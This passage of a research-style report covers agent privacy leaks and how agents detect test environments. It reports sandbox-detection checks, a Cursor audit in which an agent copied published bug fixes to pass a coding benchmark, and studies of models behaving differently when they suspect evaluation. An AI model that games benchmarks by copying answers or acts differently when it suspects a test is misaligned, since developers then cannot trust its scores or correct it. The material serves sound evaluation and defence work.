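Training for research alone made the model search more, which gave the observer more evidence. The version trained for privacy also searched more than the original, but it worded its searches differently. The share of searches that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%. The privacy-trained model kept nearly all of the improvement in research.

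Telling the original model to avoid leaks reduced them to 25.5%, mainly because the model searched the web less. The instruction's effect varied widely across the six models tested. Automatically removing all names from searches was more reliable. Together with the privacy training, it reduced leaks to 1.1%, but the model then solved only 52.6% of the tasks.

The low figures depend partly on the observer's ability. On 100 of the tasks, the original observer found leaks in 7.3% of the privacy-trained model's sessions, while Claude Opus 4.7 found them in 14.3%. Both observers ranked the three versions of the model in the same order. But the test also favours the observer, which sees every search from one task with no unrelated traffic mixed in. The training results come only from small models, so they may not apply to the larger ones that companies usually deploy.

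#### Which pages an agent opens

The pages an agent opens can reveal what its user wants to know, even if the agent is careful with its wording. Choosing one of four links on different subjects, for example, can reveal up to log₂(4) = 2 bits of this information. Several such choices can narrow a broad subject to a specific question.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng et al., 2026) tested how much a hostile website could learn this way. It used the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of the site's inferences that were right and the share of the true facts it recovered. The site scored 0.89 when inferring the subjects of 500 user questions and 0.80 when inferring the profiles of 26 test personas.

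The first score covers only the 94% of trials in which the agent reached the site and left a usable trail. The researchers had placed links to their site on pages that agents were likely to visit, so the operator of an ordinary website would probably learn less.

Four existing defences lowered the scores by at most 0.03. One was a form of information-flow control, which suggests a gap in the protection that Lahjouji and Colaco favour. A request for a public page may contain no private text, so a filter would have nothing to block.

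Liang and colleagues' own defence fetches a fixed number of pages regardless of the user's private information. The agent then chooses among the local copies, so the website can't see its choice. This cut both scores to 0.39, a large improvement, but the site could still make some correct inferences. The defence also downloads pages that the agent may never use.

### The mosaic argument

Intelligence agencies reasoned about combined information long before AI agents existed. Their mosaic theory holds that pieces of information with little or no value separately can become valuable together. *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005) traces how this reasoning entered American law. The US government uses the theory to refuse public requests for official records under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that a document that looks harmless could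 help an enemy who holds the other pieces.

According to Just Security, the government has used the argument more often since the 11 September 2001 attacks. The same reasoning can protect people from the government. Supreme Court Justices Alito and Sotomayor have supported some version of it when considering how long officials monitored someone and how much information they collected.

Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, considers the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. As an argument, it can justify withholding almost anything, because a government can always say that some unknown adversary might have the missing piece, and nobody outside can prove otherwise. Davis, a public records researcher, objects in an interview with Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough for governments to use in this way. Pozen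 calls it "essentially valid" but finds that agencies have applied it too broadly and in ways that nobody can disprove. He wants judges to examine such claims more closely.

An operator could make the same mistake with an agent. Any clock reading or file name might help someone complete a sensitive inference, so a cautious operator could withhold them all and leave the agent unable to do its job. The operator can test such a decision against the three TOP-R conditions. Before withholding a reading, the operator should be able to name the sensitive conclusion, name the other readings that would support it, and show that the conclusion becomes harder to reach without that reading.

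In the example of 4,096 companies, withholding the clock offset leaves eight candidates instead of one if the readings are independent. If the subnet already determines the offset, eight candidates remain whether or not it is withheld. The test can't prove that a reading is safe to release, because an outsider may know things that the operator hasn't thought of.

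## How agents tell a test environment from a real one

Developers test an agent to predict how it will behave in use, but the prediction fails if the agent recognises the test and behaves differently. Suppose an agent that sorts a company's email goes through 1,000 tests without deleting a single complaint. If it deletes complaints only in mailboxes it takes to be real, developers learn almost nothing from those tests about what it will do at work. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to recognise a test, or its expressed belief that it is in one.

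Many of the readings described in earlier sections can help an agent recognize a test environment. Test machines tend to have booted recently, and their home folders rarely contain personal files such as photos. Malware authors have used clues like these for more than a decade.

### Malware that checks for a sandbox

Security analysts run suspicious programs in a sandbox to see what they do. If a malicious program detects the sandbox and does nothing, the analysts may decide it is harmless. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) describes three established kinds of check for detecting a sandbox and how analysts responded to each.

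| What the program checks | Example | Analysts' response |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a virtual machine | The name of a virtual-machine maker in the hardware details | Remove or disguise the signs |
| Timing | Operations that take longer on imitated hardware | Run the program on a real computer |
| Signs of use | Browser history, event logs and personal files | Give the sandbox an artificial history |

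Signs of use can be very informative. Sui and colleagues cite an experiment in which they distinguished real computers from sandboxes with 92.86% accuracy.

The study examines traces of AI software, which the researchers call AIprints. Coding assistants and similar tools leave folders and settings on many computers, but analysts have had little reason to install them in a sandbox. The researchers collected 450 such traces from the public files of 284 open-source AI projects. They wrote programs to check for the traces and ran these programs on seven sandbox platforms and three reference machines with AI software installed. The checks needed no special permissions, and most only tested whether a folder, package or setting existed. The programs sent their results out through name lookups, which worked on all seven platforms.

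Twelve traces appeared on the reference machines, which were real computers, but in none of the sandboxes. They included the settings folders of Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, a store of downloaded models, and an OpenAI access key. Older checks for virtual machines were much less useful because they flagged the real computers slightly more often than the sandboxes. The sandboxes triggered between 1.9% and 7.6% of 269 such checks, while the reference machines triggered about 9%, partly because Windows 11 turns on some virtual-machine features by default.

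The count of twelve probably comes from only one of the reference machines. The paper reports that 27 traces from a larger list of 4,150 were found anywhere, but the second machine's detection rate of 2.4% implies about 100 traces on that machine alone. The contrast with the sandboxes would remain even if the exact number changed.

To test whether AI software caused the difference, the researchers installed it on a clean Windows computer in 214 steps. The share of the larger list they detected rose from 0.6% to 17.8%, while the share for the older checks stayed between 5.1% and 5.5%.

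The method's main weakness is that finding no traces may be very weak evidence of a sandbox, although finding one is good evidence of a real computer. In this experiment, the clean computer was real but looked like a sandbox before the first installation because it had none of the twelve traces. Suppose one real computer in five has at least one trace and no sandbox has any. If a program is equally likely to be running in either, finding none raises the probability of a sandbox from 50% to only 56%. If four real computers in five had a trace, the probability would rise to 83%, so the check will become more useful as AI tools spread.

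Sui and colleagues do not claim that malware already uses these checks. Three machines with identical hardware also cannot represent real computers in general. Analysts could plant fake traces, but an empty folder with the right name would not fool a program that looked inside it.

The study did not test language models. An agent could make the same observations without a list of checks written in advance, but it should interpret them differently. A malicious program can treat a sandbox as a strong sign of analysis because most people's computers are not sandboxes. But operators routinely put agents in sandboxes to do real work. An empty home folder and an uptime of two minutes are normal for a coding agent in the cloud, whether or not anyone is testing it. To recognise a test, the agent needs clues that are more common in tests than in ordinary sandboxed work.

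### Cursor's audit of a coding benchmark

Benchmarks based on old bugs give agents clues that they are in a test environment. SWE-bench and its successors use real bugs from public software projects. An agent receives the code as it stood before the developers fixed the bug, writes its own fix, and succeeds if the fixed program passes a set of tests. The developers' fix is usually still on the public web.

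In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor examined 731 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8, at its "Max" setting, attempted tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Another model, which was not told whether the agent had passed, read the problem and the full record of each run and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix.

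In 57% of the runs, the agent found the published repair on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the repair in the project's version history. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the repair instead of working it out.

Cursor then repeated the tests with both channels closed. It removed the version history before the agent started and blocked internet access, except to approved sites that supply software packages. It did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark.

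| Benchmark | Model | Standard score | Score with channels sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5, highest setting tested | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

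Opus 4.8 retrieved a repair in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, or about 55% of all runs (0.63 × 87.1), but sealing the channels lowered its success rate by only 14.1 points. If sealing affected only the runs with a retrieved repair, about three-quarters of them would have succeeded anyway, so the agent seems to have looked up many repairs that it could have written itself. Part of the fall may also be unrelated to copying, because blocking the internet removes documentation that a programmer would normally consult.

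Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Composer 2.5, which competes with Anthropic's models, and in the post it recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own. But Cursor reported that its own model's score fell the most on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the audit more credible. The post gives no error rate for the model that judged the runs, which weakens the audit. The model being tested also attempted more lookups when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

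The audit doesn't show that the agents believed they were in a test. Programmers often check whether somebody has already fixed a bug, and an agent might do so for the same reason. One run links this check more closely to a belief that the agent was in a test.

The task in that run came from a bug reported in 2019 in jq, a program for processing structured data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine, but that copy worked correctly. According to Cursor, the machine's software dated from after the fix. The agent inferred that the bug had already been fixed and began searching for the existing fix instead of writing a new one.

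The task presented the bug as unsolved, but the installed program dated from later, the same kind of mismatch as the certificate in the earlier example of a false clock. The newer program is strong evidence that a repair exists but weaker evidence of a test, because a programmer working on old code may well have a newer copy of the same program installed. Still, employers rarely ask for a repair that has been available for years, so a test would be a reasonable guess.

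### The version-history leak

Users of SWE-bench had reported the version-history leak in 2025. The benchmark's creators recreated old bugs by returning each project to its state before the repair, but version-control software can keep the later changes in the same folder, where an agent can find them. The maintainers had already written code to hide these changes, but it missed some. They said only recent models had begun to exploit the gap, and only in a small share of runs.

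According to Jain, the maintainers have since removed the later history from the environments they distribute, with further clean-up in early 2026. Cursor's copies predated the repair, so the 9% figure describes a leak that current copies should largely prevent. The repair does not prevent web lookups.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up that addresses both. Epoch, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, deletes all history after the date of the original bug report and blocks network access. Unlike Cursor's sealed set-up, this keeps the earlier history, which can help the agent understand why the code looks as it does.

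Closing only one channel may lead an agent to look things up through another. Poolside, a developer of coding models, reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that its agent turned to GitHub after engineers cleaned up the local copy of a project. In one logged run, the agent tried to download the public project and search its history for the relevant change, but the attempt failed.

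### Ability, stated suspicion and changed behaviour

An agent may be able to recognise a test but not consider whether it is in one. It may also suspect a test without writing about it or changing its behaviour. Researchers therefore need to measure ability, suspicion and behaviour separately.

| What researchers measure | Usual method | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to detect a test | Ask the model to classify sessions as tests or real use | Whether the model would ask itself this question while working |
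| Stated suspicion | Search the model's reasoning and answers for mentions of testing | Suspicion that the model doesn't write down |
| Changed behaviour | Change what the model knows about the test and compare its actions | Effects of clues that the researchers didn't vary |

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well models can distinguish tests from real sessions. Its score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. Asking every model the same fixed set of questions understated this ability by up to 0.08, because wording that works for one family of models may not work for another. A low score may therefore be the result of poorly worded questions.

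Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use, rather than asking it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. The classifiers separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but that information may not affect what the models do.

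Counts of how often agents say they suspect a test are hard to interpret. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) searched 1,680 agent runs for words connected with testing. Most matches were ordinary task language, such as references to a simulated service the agent was supposed to use. The search also couldn't cover encrypted reasoning, so the true rate might be higher or lower than the count. Statements about being tested can still have practical consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

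*Value Leakage* (2026) provides evidence that models behave differently when told they are being evaluated. The researchers studied whether models' own values biased their answers, then reran one experiment with a note at the start of each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation. With the note, almost all the models showed much less bias and mentioned testing more often. Only the note had changed, so it very probably caused the difference.

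The note stated outright what an agent would otherwise have to infer, so the experiment doesn't show that a file date or a host name would have the same effect. The result is also evidence against the idea that the models had assumed from the start, without saying so, that they were in a test, because the note would then have given them no new information.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments designed to catch models acting covertly. In these experiments, a model's written reasoning about being in a test could reduce covert actions, and removing this reasoning could increase them. A model that behaves well in such a test may therefore behave worse when it does not suspect one.

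### Clues in the task and clues in the environment

An agent can detect a test from the user's request or from the environment it works in. For example, a request to weaken another AI system's safeguards may suggest a test. The agent may also suspect one if it lists a folder and finds that every file has the same creation time.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether models working as research assistants would sabotage safety research at an AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The researchers used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. Petri's simulations often contained unrealistic details, such as suspiciously convenient tools, so the researchers built a version that closely imitated Claude Code.

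They then compared three sets of sessions.

| Sessions | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Institute staff using Claude Code | Ordinary | Real |
| The staff's tasks, summarised and rerun in the simulation | Ordinary | Simulated |
| Scenarios with an opportunity for sabotage | High-stakes | Simulated |

The staff's sessions and the reruns involved the same kinds of task, so any difference between them had to come mainly from the environment. The researchers showed each model one session from each set and asked which was more likely to be a test. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did best, choosing correctly 62% of the time, while most of the models scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

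The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests. Models often explained their answers by pointing out that these sessions were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the staff's. The improved simulation had hidden most of the clues in the environment, but models could still tell from the nature of the task.

Souly and colleagues also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test without any prompting.

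| Model | Without a separate reasoning step | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | 12.7% | 17.1% |

Opus, the newer model, mentioned suspecting a test about half as often as Sonnet, but it was slightly better at identifying tests when asked. A developer who looked only at how often each model mentioned its suspicions would have concluded that Opus was worse at detecting tests. GPT-5 never mentioned suspecting a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

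Many models mentioned a possible test but later reasoned as if the situation were real. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, but acknowledge that a model might misbehave only when it is confident it won't be caught.

The 62% may understate what an agent could do in a live session. The models in the comparison could only read finished records, while a live agent with doubts could check the clock, list another folder or compare two dates. Also, all the staff's sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, but each model judged simulated sessions that it had produced itself. A model could therefore have responded to differences in writing style that had nothing to do with testing, which could have raised or lowered the result.

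#### The date of a scenario

A date can also reveal a test. If a model's training data runs to 2026 and the clock shows 2024, the clock must be wrong, and a tester may have set it.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features in 11 simulated workplaces, including the date and whether people would review the agent's actions. They collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models and measured how each feature changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting the agent down.

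The four features with the largest effects were conflicts between the agent's goals and people's, and the agent's instructions about its goals, its independence and avoiding misconduct. Neither the date nor the prospect of review was among them. This is some evidence that the date alone doesn't change behaviour much, but it is weak evidence about test detection, because the researchers didn't choose the dates to make some scenarios look real and others look like tests.

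### How the clues change with model size

Smaller models seem to rely mainly on the form of a prompt. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models, ranging from 1 billion to about 14 billion parameters, to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their answers. A larger model then sorted the explanations by type.

In models with fewer than five billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons for suspecting a test concerned formatting, such as multiple-choice options, or obviously invented details. In models with about 12 billion or more, these made up about 60% of the reasons, and about 35% involved recognising a known benchmark or working out why somebody would ask the question.

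The researchers also measured how much each text fragment contributed to the classification in two of the models. The top 5% of fragments accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. Removing a few telltale phrases should therefore work less well as models grow.

Their next experiment partly confirmed this. They chose 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as tests, then used another model to rewrite them without the telltale features.

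| Model | Changed its answer to "real use" after rewriting | After rewriting and internal adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.5% | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 59.5% | 69.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 48.0% | 78.0% |
| Average of all six models | 48.2% | 70.6% |

The internal adjustment shifted a model's activity away from a pattern associated with tests. Even with both methods, the models classified almost 30% of the prompts as tests. A changed answer doesn't establish that the model would have behaved differently.

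These results may not extend to the much larger models behind most commercial agents. The models' written explanations also may not reflect how they reached their answers. One of the two prompt sets contrasted school mathematics problems with ordinary chatbot conversations, so its tests differed from real use in subject as well as format.

### Evaluation as a side channel

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, treats the problem as an information leak in which the agent learns from unintended clues whether the session is a test. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far an agent's behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour in use. The limit depends on how much information that distinguishes tests from use is available in the parts of the model that determine its actions.

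A simple case shows the reasoning. Suppose tests and real sessions are equally common and involve the same tasks. An agent can act differently in tests only to the extent that it can tell them apart, so

largest possible difference in behaviour = 2 × best possible accuracy − 1

where the difference is between the rates of some action, such as deleting a complaint. At 50% accuracy, the agent can only guess, and the difference must be zero. At 100%, it could delete every complaint in real use and none in tests. At 62%, the rates could differ by at most 24 percentage points.

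The formula requires the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the available clues, but a study can measure only the accuracy a model achieved when asked. The 62% in the Institute's study therefore doesn't guarantee a limit of 24 points. The formula also gives only a maximum, so an agent that can identify every test may still behave no differently in tests.

An agent can combine several weak clues into a reliable guess. Suppose it takes 25 independent readings, each of which lets it guess correctly 62% of the time. If it goes with the majority, it will be right almost 90% of the time. Real readings are rarely independent, as the clock offset and the subnet showed, so the gain would usually be smaller.

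Santos-Grueiro proposes training models so that simple classifiers can no longer extract the test signal from a chosen part of the network. In experiments with two openly available models, this reduced harmful behaviour that depended on the setting, without a measurable loss of usefulness. Stronger training did not always reduce the behaviour further, and in some cases the behaviour faded while the signal remained readable. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method can make such behaviour harder but cannot guarantee its removal.

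### Would cleaner metadata help?

If the task itself reveals that it is a test, correcting clocks, file dates and version histories may be wasted effort. The Institute's results support this, since models recognised the sabotage scenarios even in a convincing simulation. Familiar benchmarks have a similar problem, because changing the sandbox can't remove a task from a model's memory. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) gave models so little context that finding the files to edit should have been logically impossible, but they did far better than the researchers would have expected without prior exposure. This suggests that many of the tasks were in their training data.

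The importance of a clue in the environment, such as a reading that is three times as common in tests as in real use, depends on what the agent already suspects.

| Task | Probability of a test from the task alone | Probability after the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repair to a program | 10% | 25% |
| Opportunity to sabotage safety research | 95% | 98% |

Removing the reading matters for the ordinary repair but hardly at all for the sabotage scenario. The starting probabilities are invented, but the pattern fits the Institute's findings. A realistic environment therefore helps developers most when the task itself is ordinary.

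Souly and colleagues weaken the objection further by arguing that an agent's suspicion of a high-stakes request doesn't make a test misleading if the agent would be just as suspicious in real use. But clues in the environment, such as a false date or a leftover benchmark file, may be present only in the test, so they can make the agent behave differently there. The argument also works only if the tests resemble tasks that agents will really receive, and the Institute notes that companies probably don't yet give models many of the high-stakes tasks it simulated.

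Blocking access to published answers is worthwhile whether or not an agent recognizes the test, because copying a published repair distorts the measurement. Cursor's changes removed copied answers from the score without having to conceal the test. They would help much less with a test of whether an agent is honest or follows its operator's rules, because such a test has no published answer to hide.

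## Reducing what each call returns

Most tools return more than any one task needs, because developers write them for many tasks. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wanted to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The file tool returned the whole transaction record, and the agent sent all of it, including the card number and security code. If the tool had returned only the date and amount, the agent would not have had the rest of the record to send.

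The researchers built a test environment from 6,675 real tools and generated requests that made an agent retrieve data with one tool and pass it to an outsider with another. In 57% of these chains, the agent passed on sensitive data that neither the user's request nor the task called for. The 57% figure doesn't estimate how often everyday use leaks data, because the researchers designed the requests to trigger such transfers and a panel of language models judged which data was necessary to share.

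An operator can reduce a tool's output in five ways. The table applies each to a clock whose full reading is 14:30:05 on 7 October 2026, UTC+05:45.

| Design | The tool receives | It returns | It still reveals | It breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool | Nothing | Nothing | That the agent has no clock | Tasks that depend on the date |
| Answer a narrower question | A deadline of 9 October | "Not past" | That the deadline is still ahead | Tasks that need a different question |
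| Round the value | A request for the time | 7 October 2026 | The date | Appointments later the same day |
| Give every environment the same value | A request for the time | 08:45:05 UTC | The exact time, but not the region | Local times, unless another tool converts them |
| Invent a value | A request for the time | 1 March 2025 | Possibly that the value is false | Anything that relies on the date |

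### Removing the tool

Tests by Cheng and colleagues suggest that an agent without a clock may not notice that its information is out of date. Even without a clock, the agent can often find the date in a file listing or an error message.

Removing a field is much less disruptive when the task never uses it. Few office tasks depend on how long the machine has been running or which devices share its network, so an operator can often delete those fields and keep the rest of the tool.

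Browser makers have disagreed for years about whether websites should have a network status function. Google added one to Chrome for Android and later extended it with estimates of a connection's speed and delay. According to *Intent to Ship*, Google's notice of the extension, the aim was to give developers this information in a form they could easily act on. Mozilla objected in *DASWG*, a comment on a standards group's charter, that the information was unreliable and open to privacy abuse, and recommended that sites adapt to the bandwidth they actually get.

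Firefox for Android offered only an older version of the function. In *Intent to unship*, Dubost (2021) announced a plan to switch it off and noted that one website had failed because it expected the newer version. A partly working function can therefore cause more trouble than a missing one, because software that finds no function may use another method.

Operators could follow Mozilla's advice by removing the network status tool and letting the agent attempt its download. The attempt shows whether the connection works, although an error message may reveal more.

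A permission request is a compromise between offering a function freely and removing it. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a rule that websites need the user's permission to reach apps and services on the local network. Firefox introduces the rule gradually across desktop versions 151 to 153.

### Answering a narrower question

A tool can answer one specific question instead of describing everything it can access. W3C's *Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications* (2025), guidance from the web's main standards body, recommends letting websites query a particular value instead of returning all of them. This reduces what a site learns from each query and makes it easier to notice a site that asks for every value.

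| Tool | Full return | What a typical task needs | Reduced return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Date, time, UTC offset and uptime | Is the deadline past? | "No" |
| Network status | Host name, addresses, name-search domains, routes, neighbouring machines and open connections | Did the download fail because the machine is offline? | "Online" |
| Directory listing | Name, size, date and owner of every file in the Heron folder | How much space would deleting the folder free? | "6.2 MB" |

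The reduced listing hides the planned offer for Larkfield and still helps the user who wants to free up space. But the operator has to anticipate what information the agent will need. If the user next asks which files are duplicates, a total size doesn't help, and the operator must either write another narrow tool or restore the full listing.

Some uses of a clock require only a duration. In one version of their test, Cheng and colleagues had the surrounding software calculate the time since the last message and gave the model only that. A model can use this to judge whether a lookup is stale without learning the date. W3C's *High Resolution Time* (2026), a draft standard for browser clocks, similarly advises designers of web features to send durations between computers instead of clock readings, because the readings expose the clock's skew.

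A narrow answer can also disclose something the full return didn't contain. In 2021, Thomas Steiner of Google proposed a reduced network function for websites that would report whether a user had marked the connection as metered, usually because data costs money. Niwa (2021), in *Network Information API reboot*, rejected the proposal on behalf of Apple's browser engine team, arguing that a website could combine the answer with the user's internet address to guess their phone plan.

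Steiner replied that users would choose the setting themselves, that iPhone apps could already read it, and that the proposal exposed less than Chrome's existing function. Niwa answered that asking a phone to save data is not consent to profiling, and that the choice to save data was information the old function didn't necessarily reveal. Niwa was right that fewer fields don't guarantee less disclosure, because a decision to save data reveals more about a person than the speed of their connection does.

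### Repeated questions

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, but an agent that chooses its own questions can keep asking. Suppose a clock tool answers only whether a given day has passed, and the agent knows that it is October 2026. The agent can find the date in five questions by choosing a day near the middle of the remaining range each time.

| Question | Answer | Dates left |
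|---|---|---|
| Is it after 16 October? | No | 1 to 16 |
| Is it after 8 October? | No | 1 to 8 |
| Is it after 4 October? | Yes | 5 to 8 |
| Is it after 6 October? | Yes | 7 and 8 |
| Is it after 7 October? | No | 7 |

Each answer halves the range, so

questions needed = log₂(number of possible values), rounded up

If a machine started within the last 30 days, there are 2,592,000 possible boot times, counted to the second. A tool that returns only whether the machine started before a given moment would therefore reveal the boot time within 22 calls.

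Dating apps have leaked locations in a similar way. SC Magazine's *Location pointing vulnerability prevalent in dating apps* reports that researchers at KU Leuven could locate users of six apps to within two metres. The apps' distance filters used exact positions to decide who was nearby. An attacker could change their own claimed position until the target dropped out of the results, which showed that the target was at the filter's distance from that point. Three such points gave the target's location. Rounding the coordinates made the technique ineffective, because the results no longer depended on exact positions and repeated queries couldn't reveal them.

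Limiting the number of queries also helps. *Near-Optimal Fingerprinting with Constraints* (2016) describes how Apple, starting with iOS 9, limited iPhone apps' ability to check whether a particular other app was installed. Apps built for earlier versions could then check for at most 50 others, and apps built for iOS 9 had to declare in advance which ones they would check for.

Fifty yes-or-no answers, each equally likely to be yes or no, would carry 50 bits of information, and about 33 bits are enough to single out one person on Earth. Real answers carry much less, since few apps are installed on half of all phones, but the limit of 50 was still generous. Requiring apps to declare their questions in advance was probably the better protection, because a suspicious list was visible before anyone used the app.

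An operator can avoid the problem by not letting the agent choose the threshold. For example, the tool could take the due date from the invoice. If the agent has to supply dates, a limit of three yes-or-no questions would still let it narrow a date in October to about four possible days. The limit must cover all of the agent's sessions, or the agent can continue the search in the next one.

### Rounding the value

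In W3C's example of rounding, a device might report its battery level as 0.8 instead of 0.81234567, or as a category such as "low" or "high". Rounding hid almost all the medical conditions in the Android study by Zhou and colleagues.

A rounded clock can still reveal the exact time at the moment its reading changes. If a tool rounds down to the hour and an agent calls it every minute, the agent learns the time to within a minute when the reading changes from 14:00 to 15:00. Random variation in when the reading changes would make this estimate less precise, and so would a limit on calls.

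Browsers round their precise timers because a web page could otherwise use them to infer data it has no permission to see. The September 2026 draft of *High Resolution Time* sets the smallest allowed step at 100 microseconds, or 5 microseconds for pages that the browser isolates from other sites. Browsers may use coarser steps or add random variation. The draft states that an attacker may still recover precise estimates by repeating a measurement many times, and it calls complete prevention "practically impossible".

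Browser makers have not agreed on how coarse the timers should be. When a Google engineer proposed the 100-microsecond step for Chrome, Geoff (2021), an Apple engineer, replied that Apple's research pointed to a much higher value for vulnerable pages. Coarser timers make it harder to coordinate animation with sound or to find which part of a page is slow.

Most agents can tolerate much coarser clocks than web pages can. A clock rounded to the day is enough to date a letter or check whether a contract has expired. An agent needs a finer clock to check whether a 15:00 meeting has started, and it may need milliseconds to find out why a server is slow.

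### Giving every environment the same value

If all 4,096 companies in the earlier example returned UTC, the clock offset would no longer help anyone tell them apart.

Firefox has tested this approach at scale by giving websites standard values for the number of processor cores, the screen size and the touch input. According to Mozilla's own figures in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025), the share of users who looked unique to fingerprinting programs fell from roughly 35% to 20% after the change.

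The protections initially applied only in private browsing and the strict tracking setting. Since Firefox 151, released in 2026, all users get uniform results for available screen size, touch points and the way the browser draws certain images. Mozilla expects this to reduce the share of unique users on macOS by more than 20%.

Firefox still gives websites the user's real time zone. Mozilla's *Firefox expands fingerprint protections* explains that calendar, scheduling and conferencing tools need it, and that more aggressive blocking would break legitimate features. Hiding the time zone from an agent can cause similar problems. If the agent's clock returns UTC and it books a nine o'clock meeting for a user in Nepal, the meeting will be almost six hours off. The calendar tool could do the conversion instead, so that the agent can request nine o'clock local time without learning the offset.

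Uniform values reveal the least when many environments use them. If a single company gives all its machines the same unusual host name, that name identifies the company. A cloud provider avoids this by giving every customer's sandbox the same name.

### Returning an invented value

Returning a false value can protect the true one, but an agent that uses it will make mistakes. An agent given a false date of March 2025 may put the wrong date on an invoice or ignore a deadline in October 2026. Another reading, such as the dates on a website's certificate, can also contradict the false date and expose it.

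W3C prefers standard or empty values to random ones. It argues that designers can't easily measure how well randomisation works, and that randomisation can change how software behaves in unwanted ways. A standard value makes a user look like everyone else in a large group, whereas a user with random values tries to look like many different people, and any mistake may stand out.

Invented values are safer as placeholders that nobody relies on. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) uses them in software that rewrites the data an agent sends to its tools. The software can delete a value, generalize it, shorten it or replace it with a fictitious one, such as a sample email address. In one example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist, and the agent sends the weather service the full name and address of a cancer hospital. The software changes this to "New York, NY".

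Li and Xu tested the software on 307 calls from three models. It reduced the privacy cost by 81% to 92%, and the inputs remained valid in every call. Privacy cost is their own score, which weights each unnecessary item by its sensitivity and by how far the user can trust the recipient. Valid inputs are ones the tool could still work with, which doesn't guarantee a good answer for the user. The basic version recognised fewer than half of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

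The same four operations could reduce what tools return, but this would probably be harder because a tool's description shows which inputs it requires, while there is usually no comparable list of what the agent needs from the result.

### Path limits for file tools

An operator can also limit where a file tool may look. The *Filesystem Tool* page in Docker's agent documentation describes a tool that lists, reads and edits files. By default, the tool can reach anything the agent's process can. The operator can add a list of allowed folders, a list of forbidden ones or both, and the forbidden list takes precedence. The page's example allows the user's home folder except for two subfolders that typically hold access keys, so the tool can still read any secrets elsewhere in the home folder.

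Symbolic links complicate such limits. A symbolic link is an entry in one folder that leads to a file or folder elsewhere. Suppose an agent may read only a folder called Project, which contains a link called Notes that leads to Heron. A tool that checked only the requested name would allow a request for Project/Notes. Docker's tool finds where the link leads and checks that destination, so it refuses the request.

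If there is an allowed list, the operating system also blocks any path that leads outside the allowed folders when it opens the file, in case somebody has changed the link since the first check. With either list, the tool also rejects links whose destination doesn't exist, because an agent could otherwise use one to create a file outside the permitted area.

When the tool refuses a path, it returns an error without accessing the disk, so an agent can't use the error to test whether a hidden file exists, as it sometimes can with "permission denied" messages. The agent can still see from the error that a restriction applies, which Docker intends so that the agent can change its plan.

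Docker's tool also leaves version-control folders out of listings and searches by default. If a folder contains nothing else, the tool reports how many entries it has hidden. This keeps the agent from mistaking the empty result for a fault, but it reveals that hidden entries exist.

Path limits don't reduce what an agent learns inside an allowed folder. An agent assigned to tidy the shared drive still sees every file name in Heron. The limits apply only to the file tool, so an agent that can run commands also needs a sandbox.

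### Separate views inside containers

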